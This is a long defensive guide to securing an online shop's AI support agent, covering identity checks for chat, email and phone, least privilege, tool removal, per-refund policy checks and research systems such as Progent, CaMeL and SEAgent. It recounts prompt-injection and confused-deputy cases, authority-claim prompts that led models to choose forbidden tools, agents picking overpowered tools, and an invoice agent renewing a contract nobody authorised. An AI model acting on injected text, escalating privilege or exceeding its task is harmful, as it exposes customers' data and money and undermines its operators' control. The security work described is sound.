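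CyberScoop conflates BodySnatcher with an earlier AppOmni finding that ServiceNow agents can enlist one another. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* distinguishes the two, reporting that ServiceNow fixed BodySnatcher but left the cooperation between agents "as designed".

Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026), in *Hacking AI customer service agents*, also reported support agents that accepted identities without verifying them. De Ceukelaire presented the research at the security conference DEF CON 34, and it earned over $50,000 in bounties for reporting flaws.

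### What web chat, email and telephone prove

The session design works best in web chat, where the customer can sign in using the browser they already have open. Emails and telephone calls arrive without a session, so the shop has to create one or handle the request without it.

| Channel | What the shop has at the start | What remains unknown | How the customer can prove identity |
|---|---|---|---|
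| Chat without sign-in | Whatever the person types | Who is typing | Sign in on the shop's page |
| Chat after sign-in | A verified customer number | Whether the same person is still there | Already done, apart from fresh checks |
| Email | The sender's stated address | Whether the account holder wrote it | Move to the signed-in chat |
| Telephone | The number the call displays | Who is speaking | Enter a code from a registered device |

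NIST does not allow services to send sign-in codes by email. Someone may be able to open the mailbox with only a password, and an attacker may intercept or reroute the message. An email from the customer's address is even weaker evidence of identity, because the address may be forged.

The shop can still explain its returns policy to anyone by email. It can also answer questions about an order if its email tool writes only to the address on the account, because the details then go to the account holder's mailbox, whoever asked. That safeguard isn't enough for requests for action, such as a refund or a change of address, because the action takes effect no matter who receives the reply. For those, the agent should ask the customer to open the shop's app or website and continue there. It should not include a sign-in link, since customers who get used to such links in support emails will be easier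 to deceive with a fake one.

**Telephone.** The number displayed for a caller also doesn't prove who is calling. A code sent by text or voice call is better evidence, but a criminal who persuades the mobile operator to redirect a customer's number will receive that customer's codes. NIST restricts the use of these codes. The service has to offer customers another method, and should check for warning signs, such as a recent SIM card change, before sending a code.

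The shop's own app is a stronger route. The app displays a code, the caller enters it on the keypad, and the telephone software checks it without involving the model. Tapping a button marked "Yes, this is me" would be quicker, but NIST no longer accepts simple approval because attackers send repeated requests until a tired customer agrees. NIST's rules for codes sent to a customer's device would suit the shop. Each code must have at least six random digits, expire within ten minutes and work only once, and issuing a new code must not reset the limit on wrong guesses. If the shop allowed five guesses at a six-digit code, someone guessing at random would have a 1 in 200,000 chance of success.

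None of these codes resists phishing, and neither does a password. A customer who types them into a fake page, like the one that Blue41's planted message could have led to at bunq, gives the attacker what they need to open a genuine session. The session design, working as intended, would then return that customer's records to the attacker. Cryptographic keys such as passkeys resist phishing because they do not work on a fake site. NIST requires services at its middle level of assurance, which demands two factors, to offer at least one method that resists phishing.

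Telephone support has long relied on **security questions**, such as the name of a first school or the last digits of an official number, and vendors now use them with AI too. ServiceNow's *Knowledge-based authentication (Security Questions)* (2025) describes them as an option for callers to its AI voice agents. It recommends them for low-risk uses but advises against making them the only check on sensitive operations, because impostors can guess the answers, find them in public records or trick people into revealing them.

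NIST is stricter and does not accept security questions for authentication. NIST's *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers*, written for the previous edition, explains that the answers are often private but not secret. People also reuse answers on many sites. Because they remember their answers only roughly ("Central High" or "Central High School"), services often have to store them in readable form.

That last problem gets worse with an AI agent. If the model decides whether a rough answer is close enough, the caller's own words can influence the decision.

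The stricter position seems right for the shop. Questions about opening hours need no check, and asking for a postcode, which appears on every parcel, doesn't protect a home address well enough. That leaves few requests that need a check and for which a security question would be enough.

### When to ask for proof again

A session shows only that somebody signed in, possibly weeks ago. NIST recommends that a one-factor sign-in last at most 30 days, and that a two-factor sign-in end after 24 hours, or after one hour without activity. A month is convenient for a customer checking on a delivery, but far too long if a stranger has picked up the laptop and wants to change the account.

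Contact details need the most care because other protections depend on them. An attacker who changes the email address on an account will receive every later message, perhaps including password reset codes. NIST treats a new phone number for receiving codes as a new way to sign in. Before adding one, the customer must authenticate at the level the new number will allow, or at the highest level the account supports if that is lower. The service must then notify the customer through a channel independent of the change and explain what to do if they didn't request it. For the shop, this means writing to the old address as well as the new one.

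A fresh check also makes sense before the shop sends a refund to a different card or redirects a parcel. The £40 refund for the kettle does not need one if the money goes back to the card that paid, because an impostor would gain nothing.

The software has to run the fresh check itself, because an injected instruction could make the model report that the customer had passed when they hadn't. When the model requests a change of address, the software holds the request, shows its own sign-in prompt and records in the session when the customer passes. The tool then runs only if the session contains a successful check from, say, the last five minutes.

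An agent can also keep working after the customer has left, for instance while it waits for a courier to confirm a collection. It may use an access token, a credential that lets software act on a customer's behalf. NIST notes that these tokens can long outlast the session and forbids services from treating one as a sign that the customer is present. The agent can finish the courier booking, but a sensitive change should wait until the customer returns.

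### Customers who cannot pass the check

Every stricter check will also stop some genuine customers, who forget passwords, lose phones and change numbers. NIST asks organisations to assess first the damage an impostor could do, then the problems the identity system itself creates, including those of privacy and usability. In answers about the previous edition, NIST (2022) explained that higher levels of assurance bring more complexity and "potential for failure", so the highest level is not always the right choice.

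If, for illustration, 1,200 of the shop's 2,000 daily conversations concerned an account and 3% of those customers could not sign in, 36 people a day would need another way to prove their identity. At ten minutes each, they would take up six hours of staff time, roughly one employee's day. The shop could avoid this work by accepting an email address as proof, but then anyone who knew a customer's email address could read that customer's orders. This would be true for all 200,000 accounts.

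The shop can make sign-in easier for customers without weakening the check. It should ask them to sign in only when a request requires it, so that a customer who is locked out can still get general advice. NIST encourages services to have each customer register at least two ways of signing in, so that losing a phone doesn't lock them out. It also advises public services to let several people register the same device, since families share phones, and to provide alternatives for people with poor mobile coverage.

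Customers who bought without an account are harder to help because they have nothing to sign in with. The shop could send a code to the email address on the order and open a session that shows only that order and allows no changes. NIST would not accept this as authentication. It may still be a reasonable trade-off for a £40 kettle if the session hides the delivery address, but a pharmacy should not use this method.

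Customers who have lost every means of signing in need account recovery, which NIST calls the weak point of many systems. Companies are tempted to use cheap backup checks because support staff cost money, and helpful staff can be persuaded. An AI agent can be persuaded too, so it should hand these customers to a separate recovery process and have no tool that can reset an account.

An online shop has usually never checked its customers' identity documents, so it cannot repeat that check to recover an account. NIST allows such accounts to rely on recovery codes, including codes sent by email, even though it bars email for everyday sign-in. Other safeguards are that recovery is rare, may involve a long wait and always triggers a notice to the customer. Accounts that normally require two factors need stronger proof for recovery, such as two codes obtained by different methods.

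The staff who take over from the agent have to apply the same standard. Otherwise, an attacker could bypass the agent's checks by telling staff that the chat did not work and giving a customer's name and postcode. NIST also requires a complaints procedure that customers can easily find and use, and expects the service to assess whether that procedure resolves their problems. The shop could count how many people fail each check and how many of them later turn out to be genuine customers, then adjust the checks accordingly.

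## Give the agent only the access its work needs

Once the shop can confirm who is asking, it has to decide what the agent may read and do for that person. Often the agent needs no customer data. For example, it can answer questions about opening hours or the returns policy from information the shop already publishes.

If 1,200 of the shop's 2,000 daily conversations concern an account, as in the earlier illustration, the other 800 can go to a general agent with no connection to the CRM. An attacker who steered this agent could make it give wrong answers but could not get a customer's record out of it. A second agent with account access would start only after the customer signed in.

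Some account questions don't need an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to consider other ways of handling repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value work. For example, if the dispatch email included a tracking link, a customer who had ordered a kettle could see where it was without contacting support.

### The advice to keep agents away from sensitive work

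The same guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out much of a support agent's work, which involves personal data such as home addresses and payments such as refunds.

The case for going further is largely that it saves staff time. If the shop's 1,200 daily account conversations took an employee six minutes each, they would take 120 hours, or about 16 people's working days. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, lists customer service among the uses of agents and calls it "understandable" that early adopters put immediate value ahead of security. It also warns that returning to outdated security practices could erode that value. Leaving the work to staff also has risks, as the Workday theft showed.

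The agencies write for governments and critical infrastructure as well as industry, and a mistake at a power company can do far more harm than a mistaken refund. They also seem to expect some organisations to go beyond low-risk work, since they recommend human approval for high-impact actions and short-lived credentials for privileged ones. An organisation that followed the low-risk rule would seldom need these safeguards.

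A task's risk depends partly on the access the agent is given to do it. Telling a signed-in customer when the kettle will arrive is a modest risk if the agent can read only that customer's orders, but a serious one if it can read everyone's. For the invented shop, it seems acceptable to let the agent read the customer's own orders and make small refunds to the card used for the purchase. It doesn't seem acceptable to let the agent change an account's email address, because password resets may depend on that address. A pharmacy or a bank has reason to follow the agencies' advice more closely.

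They also warn against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, and no business case justifies ignoring that warning. They recommend that organisations start with low-risk tasks, add access in stages and withdraw it if the agent performs badly.

OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of security risks, adds a principle called *least agency* in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (December 2025), which says that developers should not give an agent autonomy that its task doesn't require. Least privilege limits what the agent can access, while least agency also limits how much it decides for itself. For example, the shop sends a confirmation email after every refund. If ordinary software sends that email automatically, instead of the model requesting it, the agent doesn't need an email tool, and an attacker who steers the agent has one fewer way to send records out.

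### A separate identity for each agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that every agent have its own cryptographic keys and be listed in a register of approved agents. Other systems should refuse any agent or key not in the register. NIST also argues that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates them, because shared credentials make it unclear who did what.

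Suppose the shop's account agent and a second agent that sorts incoming email share a CRM login. That login must have every right that either agent needs, so each agent can do the other's work. With separate logins, the shop can let the sorting agent read cases but allow only the account agent to issue refunds. Neither agent should be able to change its own rights.

A separate identity makes it possible to limit an agent's access, but someone still has to set the limits. An agent with its own key and full access to the CRM can do everything there that it could do with a borrowed administrator's password.

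Official guidance on limiting agents' access is still being prepared. In the draft paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) to apply existing identity standards to agents. They ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how an agent should prove that it acts on someone's behalf. The possible uses they propose to study are office work, security analysis and software development. Customer support is not included, though the project might cover public-facing agents later.

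The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference session description *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Identiverse). On 15 September NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. Booth (2026) continued the blog series on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The project itself has not got far, and NCCoE's web page for it, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". The page uses "SI" (for "Super Intelligence") where the February paper had "AI". A shop that sets up a support agent now can follow general identity standards but has no finished NIST guide to agents.

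### The customer's authority or a shared account

When the agent requests an order from the CRM, it can use the customer's access rights or those of a *service account*, an account that belongs to a program. If it uses the customer's rights, the CRM receives a token that names customer 48213 and returns only what that customer may see. If it uses a service account, it has the same rights whoever is asking.

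Service accounts are easier to set up because developers configure the access once. But they also turn the agent into a confused deputy, a program that can be made to use its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack* describes a month-long test of two agents already in use at a company, one for IT and security questions and one for software developers. The agents carried out requests through service accounts that had more rights than the employee asking.

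In Slack threads with several participants, an agent also confused one person's context with another's and leaked colleagues' Gmail and Zoom data. Even if the agent acts with the requester's authority, the company would have to keep each person's data out of conversations that others can read, because the thread may already contain data that the agent fetched for someone else.

Beede presented these findings as a poster at DEF CON 34. Both agents served employees, whom a company can at least identify and discipline. A customer-support agent with the same design would give anyone who opened the chat window the agent's own access.

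The shop's account agent should therefore act with the customer's authority by default. If the CRM has no logins for customers, the shop's own tool software can hold the service account and add the verified customer number to each query. Someone with a stolen key could bypass that software, so the shop should also restrict the service account to the tables and operations the tools use.

Some work, such as sorting overnight email, happens without a customer present to authorize the agent's access. For that job, the agent needs a service account that can read only open cases.

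### Remove the tools the agent does not need

A shop can forbid a tool in an agent's instructions or remove the agent's access to it. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, compared the two methods. The test used 507 tools for services such as payments, messaging and customer records. The tools were catalogued in the format of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard through which agents find and call tools. Each of the 200 tasks encouraged an agent to use a tool from outside its own area. Some tasks openly requested the forbidden operation, while others hinted at it, included a claim of special authority or began with a harmless request.

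Uppala ran every task under three conditions. In the first, the model received between 71 and 182 tools, both permitted and forbidden, and no rule about which it could use. The second added a written rule that listed the permitted tools and prohibited all others. In the third, software removed the forbidden tools beforehand, so the model received only the permitted ones. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

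| Model | No rule | Written rule | Tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The written rule helped two of the models a lot and the third only a little. Requests that claimed special authority were especially effective against Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose a forbidden tool in response to 96% of them without the rule and 22% with it.

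The first two columns probably overstate how often a deployed agent would misbehave, because Uppala required the models to pick a tool every time. In a separate run, the models could decline, and 100 of the requests needed a tool the agent was not permitted to use. With only the written rule, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool in 99% of those cases, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. All three are small models, and Uppala tried only one wording of the rule. A larger model or a better rule might do well, but a shop would have to test each new model to find out.

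The zeros in the last column follow from the design, so they would hold for any model. Removing a tool limits what the surrounding software will run, even if an attacker's text overrides a written rule. Uppala's software checks permissions twice, first to leave forbidden tools off the list and then to refuse any request for one. The refusal provides the guarantee, because if the software only hid the refund tool, a model that produced the tool's name anyway could still issue a refund.

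Removing tools takes little computing time. Uppala's software prepared a typical list in about 1.5 milliseconds on a single test machine. The effect on ordinary work varied by model. Of 140 permitted requests, Llama completed 77.9% correctly with the written rule and 82.1% with tools removed. Qwen's rate fell from 60.7% to 48.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's barely changed. The software never blocked a permitted request, so Uppala attributes the differences to the changed list of tools. After shortening the list, a shop should check that its agent still works properly.

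The shop cannot permanently remove its refund tool, but most conversations don't need it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes showing an agent a risky tool only when the task requires it and a trusted source has confirmed that the agent may use it. In one example, an agent summarising an email has no tools for sending, forwarding or deleting email, so instructions planted in the message cannot make it take those actions.

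The shop could make the refund tool visible to the agent only after the order software confirms that the signed-in customer's parcel arrived within the refund period. The confirmation must not come from the conversation. In a controlled test, Iyer and Babu found that their method stopped injected text from triggering calls to hidden tools, and they saw the same pattern with seven commercially hosted models. The protection failed when they let the injected text forge the confirmation.

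### Do not rely on the model to choose the weaker tool

An agent may have access to two tools that can do the same job, one far more powerful than the other. The shop might give its agent one tool that looks up a single customer's orders and another that searches the whole order database. Under least privilege, the agent should use the first whenever it is enough, but the model chooses which one to call.

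*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 11 models chose tools with more power than a task needed. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios offered three ordinary tools and three overpowered ones, and any of the six could complete the task. The ordinary tools sometimes returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted how often a model used an overpowered tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones.

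Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. In the business scenarios, which include online retail, the rate ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 61.8% for Qwen3-8B.

Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in only 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 more scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in another 35 after trying two. At the shop, a brief CRM fault could lead an agent to switch from the narrow lookup to the database search, even without an attacker. The tool software can reduce this risk by retrying the narrow lookup before reporting an error to the model.

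Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce its unnecessary use of powerful tools. In one model, it cut the score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but such use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool choice worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate of unnecessary use to 27.0%. A written instruction to prefer the weakest sufficient tool also helped, but less so once tools began to fail.

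In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tried an easier remedy, which was to add a label to each tool's description. The label gave the type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10, but the models were free to ignore it. In October 2026 they ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models under five conditions: the labels, a least-privilege instruction, both together, neither, and an irrelevant label that gave the tool's response time.

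The privilege labels had their largest effect on Qwen3.5-397B, with these results:

| What the model received | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels alone halved the first figure, a drop of 19.3 percentage points, but hardly changed the other two. The model still tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one, although every ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. The instruction prevented more of these cases, perhaps because it told the model to retry. The irrelevant label did not reduce early use of powerful tools for any model, so the content of the privilege labels mattered.

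Other models behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom used a powerful tool, but it often stopped and reported the errors instead of retrying. It finished only 19.9% of tasks when it received neither aid. Llama 3.1 8B chose a powerful tool too early in 12.9% of scenarios, compared with 55.9% in the test by Yang and colleagues, which suggests the rates depend heavily on the set-up. Both studies used simulated tools, and real tools may overlap less neatly.

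Parkinson and colleagues present the labels as an addition to enforced limits. The labels are worth adding where the shop has to keep two overlapping tools. If the agent can do its job without the database search, the shop should remove the search.

### Limit the records and fields

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes the company's test travel agent, whose lookup tool returned one booking at a time but did not check whose booking it was. When a user asked about several booking numbers, the agent ran the tool once for each and put all the results in one reply.

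A limit of one record per request does little if the model can make many requests. Taking the customer number from the session would have prevented this.

The exposure of card details was a separate mistake. A travel agent needs dates and destinations to answer questions about a trip, but has little reason to read a full card number. If the tool had left out the card details, the missing ownership check would still have exposed other people's travel plans, but not their cards. Tenable's restrictive instructions to the agent did not prevent the disclosure. Software should remove unneeded fields before the result reaches the model, because anything the model receives can end up in a reply.

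Sometimes the model needs only a conclusion drawn from a field. When the agent is deciding whether the kettle qualifies for a refund, the tool can return "within the refund period: yes" instead of the customer's purchase history.

The shop can estimate how much data the agent can read by multiplying the number of records it can open by the number of fields it can see in each. Suppose a full customer record has 40 fields and support work needs six: the order number, product, price, delivery date, delivery status and refund status. The table uses illustrative figures to compare three levels of access.

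| Access | Records | Fields in each | Values exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared account with full access | 200,000 | 40 | 8,000,000 |
| Open support cases | 3,000 | 6 | 18,000 |
| One signed-in customer | 1 | 6 | 6 |

Most of the reduction between the first two rows comes from limiting which records the agent can access. If the shop cut the fields to six but left all 200,000 records accessible, the agent would still expose 1,200,000 values. If it limited the agent to open cases but left all 40 fields accessible, the agent would expose 120,000.

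The figure of six is for one conversation, so an attacker who steered all 2,000 conversations in a day could collect 12,000 values. A stolen card number does more harm than a stolen delivery date, so the shop should look at which fields remain as well as how many. It should calculate separately what each stored key can read, because a thief who uses a key directly can get all of that data.

### Separate reading from writing

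Tenable's agent needed permission to edit bookings so that it could change dates or the number of guests. That permission also covered the price, so the agent could cut the price of a trip to $0.

The agent's permission to edit records was much broader than its task required. Tenable advises companies to limit write access to particular fields or values, even if that means splitting up the data store. Tenable sells a product for monitoring such agents, but companies can follow this advice without buying it.

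The shop can replace a general "update order" tool with one that changes only the delivery date. The new tool has no price field, so the model can't use it to change the price. Similarly, the refund tool can take an order number, and the software can look up what the customer paid.

Write access also lets an attacker destroy data. In another hypothetical scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an agent that installs software updates can write to every part of the file system. An insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and clear the firewall logs, and it does both. The agent needed to write to some files, but not the logs. The agencies recommend classifying each action by its impact, its likelihood and how easy it is to reverse. On that basis, the shop might let the agent add a note to a case but never delete one.

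### Decide how long access lasts

Developers often give an agent a key that never expires, because that is the quickest way to get it working. NIST warns that such keys end up in configuration files and logs, where others can find them. Many of these keys also give access to an entire service.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire when the job is done, with extra rights granted only while they are needed. For the kettle refund, the shop's software could issue a token that permits one refund on one order and expires after five minutes.

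A short lifetime mainly protects cases opened after a theft. If the shop opened 150 new cases a day and the stolen key never expired, the thief could read another 4,500 cases over the next 30 days, or 27,000 more values. Even a 15-minute token might not protect the cases already open, because a program could copy their 18,000 values within minutes. Limiting the records the agent can read reduces that first loss.

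Token expiry helps little while an attacker still controls the agent, because the software will keep issuing the agent new tokens. It also doesn't stop a thief who uses a stolen token straight away. For that case, NIST points to methods that tie a token to a cryptographic key held by the program that requested it, so a thief who copied only the token could not use it.

An agent can also keep access that someone believes they have removed. In the Slack test, Beede found that an agent could still reach GitHub, a service for storing software code, after the user had disconnected it. After disconnecting a service, the shop should send a harmless request with the old token and confirm that the service refuses it.

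### When an attacker misuses a permitted tool

The agent must keep its refund tool because refunding broken kettles is part of its job. A customer whose kettle arrived intact can still persuade the agent to issue a refund. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that hiding risky tools does not stop an attacker from misusing one after the software has legitimately made it available, or from getting the model to fill in a request wrongly. Hiding risky tools also fails if a developer labels one as safe.

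Uppala lists other attacks that removing tools does not stop. Someone who steals the key that signs agents' credentials can grant an agent any role. A malicious tool description can enter the catalogue of permitted tools. An agent with few tools can also pass a task to another agent that has more.

Permitted tools can also be dangerous in combination. For example, one tool might change the email address on an account, and another might then email the order history to that address. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that companies miss such risks when they review permissions one at a time. The paper focuses on groups of agents, where one agent may write what another reads, or approve access it does not have itself. It offers a mathematical way to find combinations that deserve review, but no evidence of how often attackers exploit them. The shop can start more simply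 by listing the agent's tools and checking what each pair could do together.

Even an agent with very narrow access can cost the shop money. If an attacker steered all 2,000 conversations in a day and obtained a £40 refund in each, the shop would lose £80,000 through a tool the agent was allowed to use. To prevent this, the software has to check each refund's order and amount.

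## Check every action when it is requested

Ordinary software can check each refund the model requests before any money moves. Limiting which tools the model has cannot replace this check, because a £40 refund on the customer's own kettle and a £400 refund on a stranger's order use the same tool.

### From request to decision

Rose and colleagues pair the policy decision point with a *policy enforcement point*, which stands in front of the resource and carries out the decision. For the broken kettle, the steps are:

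1. The model proposes a call: refund £40 on order 2086.
2. The enforcement point holds the call and sends it to the decision point, with the agent's identity and the customer number from the session.
3. The decision point looks up the order and applies the shop's refund rule.
4. It logs its decision and returns it.
5. The enforcement point runs or refuses the refund and reports the result to the model.

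The decision depends on the agent's identity, the customer, the action, its arguments (here an order number and an amount) and the context, such as how much the agent has already refunded that day. Rose and colleagues also count the time of the request, unusual behaviour and reports of active attacks as context. The model supplies only the action and its arguments. The shop's systems supply everything else, so a customer's message cannot change it.

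Rose and colleagues want the enforcement point as close to the resource as possible because it can't control anything that happens beyond it. If the shop puts it between the model and the tools, it will check every request the model makes, but a thief who has stolen the agent's key could bypass it by contacting the payment system directly. A check in front of the payment system would cover both the model's requests and the thief's.

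Rose and colleagues wrote their principles for work within and between organisations. They exclude anonymous public and consumer-facing services because a company cannot impose its internal policies on customers, though they think some policies could apply to registered customers. The shop can't require its customers to update their laptops, but it can check everything the agent requests, because the agent is its own software. A later NIST practice guide describes 19 example systems, built with 24 collaborators using commercially available technology, that a company can work from.

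Anthropic applied the same principles to agents in its May 2026 guide. It recommends tying permissions to each task and warns that traditional access controls will not stop an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately holds. The recommendations come in three tiers, Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, for organisations that differ in maturity and risk tolerance. ForkLog reports that the guide draws on Rose and colleagues' work and on guidelines that the US National Security Agency began publishing in 2026.

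According to a summary by the vendor Sprinto, the guide also suggests judging any control by whether it makes an attack impossible or only tedious. An attacker using AI can make 10,000 attempts for little more than the cost of ten, so a control that only makes an attack tedious protects very little. A £50 limit in the payment software passes this test because no wording in the chat can raise it, but a model's tendency to refuse odd refunds fails.

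OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives an example of an action that falls within an agent's permissions but that nobody authorised. An agent that processes invoices finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but its task was to process invoices, and renewing the subscription means signing a contract. A decision point that checked only the credential and the payment limit would allow the renewal.

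### One refund rule

The shop's rule for refunds could look like this:

```
when the agent requests refund(order, amount):

    customer = customer number from the session
    record   = entry for this order in the order database

    if   record belongs to customer
    and  amount is at most £50
    and  amount is at most the total of record
    and  record shows no earlier refund
    then
         pay amount to the card that paid for the order
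         mark record as refunded
    otherwise
         do not pay; a member of staff decides
```

The table runs three requests through it. All of them come from the session of customer 48213, and the figures are illustrative.

| Time | Request | What the shop's records show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | £40 on order 2086 | This customer's kettle, £40, no earlier refund | The software pays |
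| 10:05 | £400 on order 1043 | An order that belongs to customer 71550 | Refused: wrong customer, and above £50 |
| 10:09 | £40 on order 2086 | The same kettle, refunded at 10:02 | Refused: earlier refund |

The requests at 10:02 and 10:09 are identical. Only the shop's refund record has changed, so the shop would refund the kettle twice if it checked the request without checking that record.

The refund software has to pay and mark the order as refunded in one indivisible step, because otherwise two requests that arrive together could both pass the check for an earlier refund. It should also accept only positive amounts, since a negative amount would satisfy the "at most £50" limit.

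The rule still cannot verify that the kettle was broken, so a customer who lies about it gets £40 back, once. It also checks each order separately, so the shop needs a daily limit on total refunds. With a limit of £2,000, the software would pay 50 refunds of £40 and leave the rest to staff.

Instead of writing a rule, the shop could ask a second language model to judge each refund. Christodorescu and colleagues object that a model that refuses 99% of improper requests still approves 1%, which an attacker can search for, and that nobody can prove the model will always apply a policy. A second model may still be useful for questions that no database can answer, such as whether a photograph shows a cracked kettle, but it should not be able to overrule the limit.

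### What a cached decision costs

An access token often acts as a cached decision, like those in the Five Eyes scenario. Suppose the shop's software gives the agent a refund token at 10:00 that is valid for 60 minutes. At 10:05 a staff member notices strange refunds and withdraws the agent's permission to issue refunds. If the payment system checks only that the token is genuine and has not expired, it will keep accepting the token until 11:00, 55 minutes after the permission was withdrawn. With 2,000 conversations spread evenly over the day, the agent would handle about 76 in that time.

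The gap lasts for the time left on the token when the shop withdraws access. If withdrawal is equally likely at any moment in the token's lifetime, the average gap is half that lifetime, or 30 minutes for a one-hour token and two and a half minutes for a five-minute one. A shorter lifetime therefore reduces the gap but doesn't eliminate it.

The decision point has to look up the agent's current rights at every request. In Rose and colleagues' design, it can also order the enforcement point to cut an open connection. Their triggers for a new check during a session include elapsed time, a request for a new resource, a change to a resource and unusual activity. OpenAI advises that suspending an agent should stop new credentials from being issued, end the agent's current tasks and sessions, and notify the other systems it uses. The company running the agent should then verify that access issued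 earlier has stopped.

A check made when an action is requested can still use outdated information. If the decision point read a copy of the refund records that the shop updated once an hour, at 10:09 it would find no earlier refund and approve the second payment. The decision point needs the live record for any fact that the agent's own actions can change.

### Progent: rules about calls and arguments

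The refund rule is short because the shop knows in advance what a proper refund looks like. Researchers have built more general mechanisms for agents whose tasks vary. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a program between the agent and its tools that checks each call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments, such as an exact value, a maximum or a text pattern. In the May 2026 version, the program applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. A blocked call can end the run, go to a person or return an error that lets the agent try something else.

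A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. In one example, the user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list emailed by a colleague. The initial rules permit only a search for that email. The list turns out to require reading recent messages and posting a summary on Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for both. Once the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack rule to allow sending the summary only to the user.

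An attacker may have written the text that prompts a revision. Progent therefore has the model decide whether a revision is needed before it reads the tool's result. After the model has proposed new rules, an SMT solver, a program that can prove whether one set of logical conditions implies another, compares them with the old ones. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that the current policy *P* allows, the new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only when

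*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*.

A policy revision that would allow even one new call needs approval. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. It holds even if an attacker completely fools the model that writes the rules, because the model cannot add a permission without that approval. In their tests, 6% of revisions needed approval.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's result may cause Progent to loosen its restrictions when it updates them. The solver will detect such a change, so the remaining risk is that whoever reviews it approves it by mistake. The paper also notes that Progent does not protect against attacks on the agent's written replies, which can reveal a record in a support chat.

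The shop could express its £50 limit directly in Progent. Checks on the order's total and owner are harder to express, because Progent's conditions apply to the values in the call, which include neither. After the order lookup, a policy revision would have to restrict the refund tool to order 2086 and at most £40.

A more serious problem for customer support is that Shi and colleagues assume the user is honest and that attacks arrive only in the data the agent reads. A support agent's users are strangers, so if a model wrote the refund rules from a user's first message, an attacker could influence the agent's starting permissions. Progent also accepts fixed rules from the organisation, which take priority over anything the model writes. A shop that uses Progent should set its refund limit as a fixed rule that forbids larger amounts.

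### CaMeL: tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a 2025 design whose code Google Research published, separates planning from reading. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to fulfil it. Another reads untrusted text, such as emails, but cannot call tools. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks whether a policy allows that call to use values from those sources.

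Suppose a customer asks for a refund and an email confirming it. The planning model writes a program that looks up the order, refunds it and emails the address on the account. An instruction hidden in an old delivery note cannot add a step to this program, because the planning model never reads the note. If an email address from the note ended up in the email call, the software would have a record of where it came from, and a policy could block the call.

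Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested CaMeL and found that it planned the right steps in the right order, but untrusted text changed an argument in one of the calls, and the agent gave access to the wrong person. A fixed plan does not guarantee correct arguments when the user has told the agent to take one from a message that an outsider could have written. The shop can avoid this problem for refunds because every value except the amount should match its own records, which also set a ceiling on the amount.

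CaMeL also treats the user's request as trustworthy, so it produces a valid refund plan for a customer who lies about a kettle. It is harder to install than Progent. Shi and colleagues point out that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design, whereas Progent can be placed in front of an existing agent's tools.

### SEAgent: labels and paths between agents

Ji and colleagues built their system, SEAgent, on mandatory access control, which sets central rules that no program can exempt itself from. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, how private its results are and whether they are trustworthy. Agents and document stores have labels too. While the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of how information has moved between users, agents, tools and stores. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the path that led to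 the call against its policies, each of which can allow the call, deny it or ask the user.

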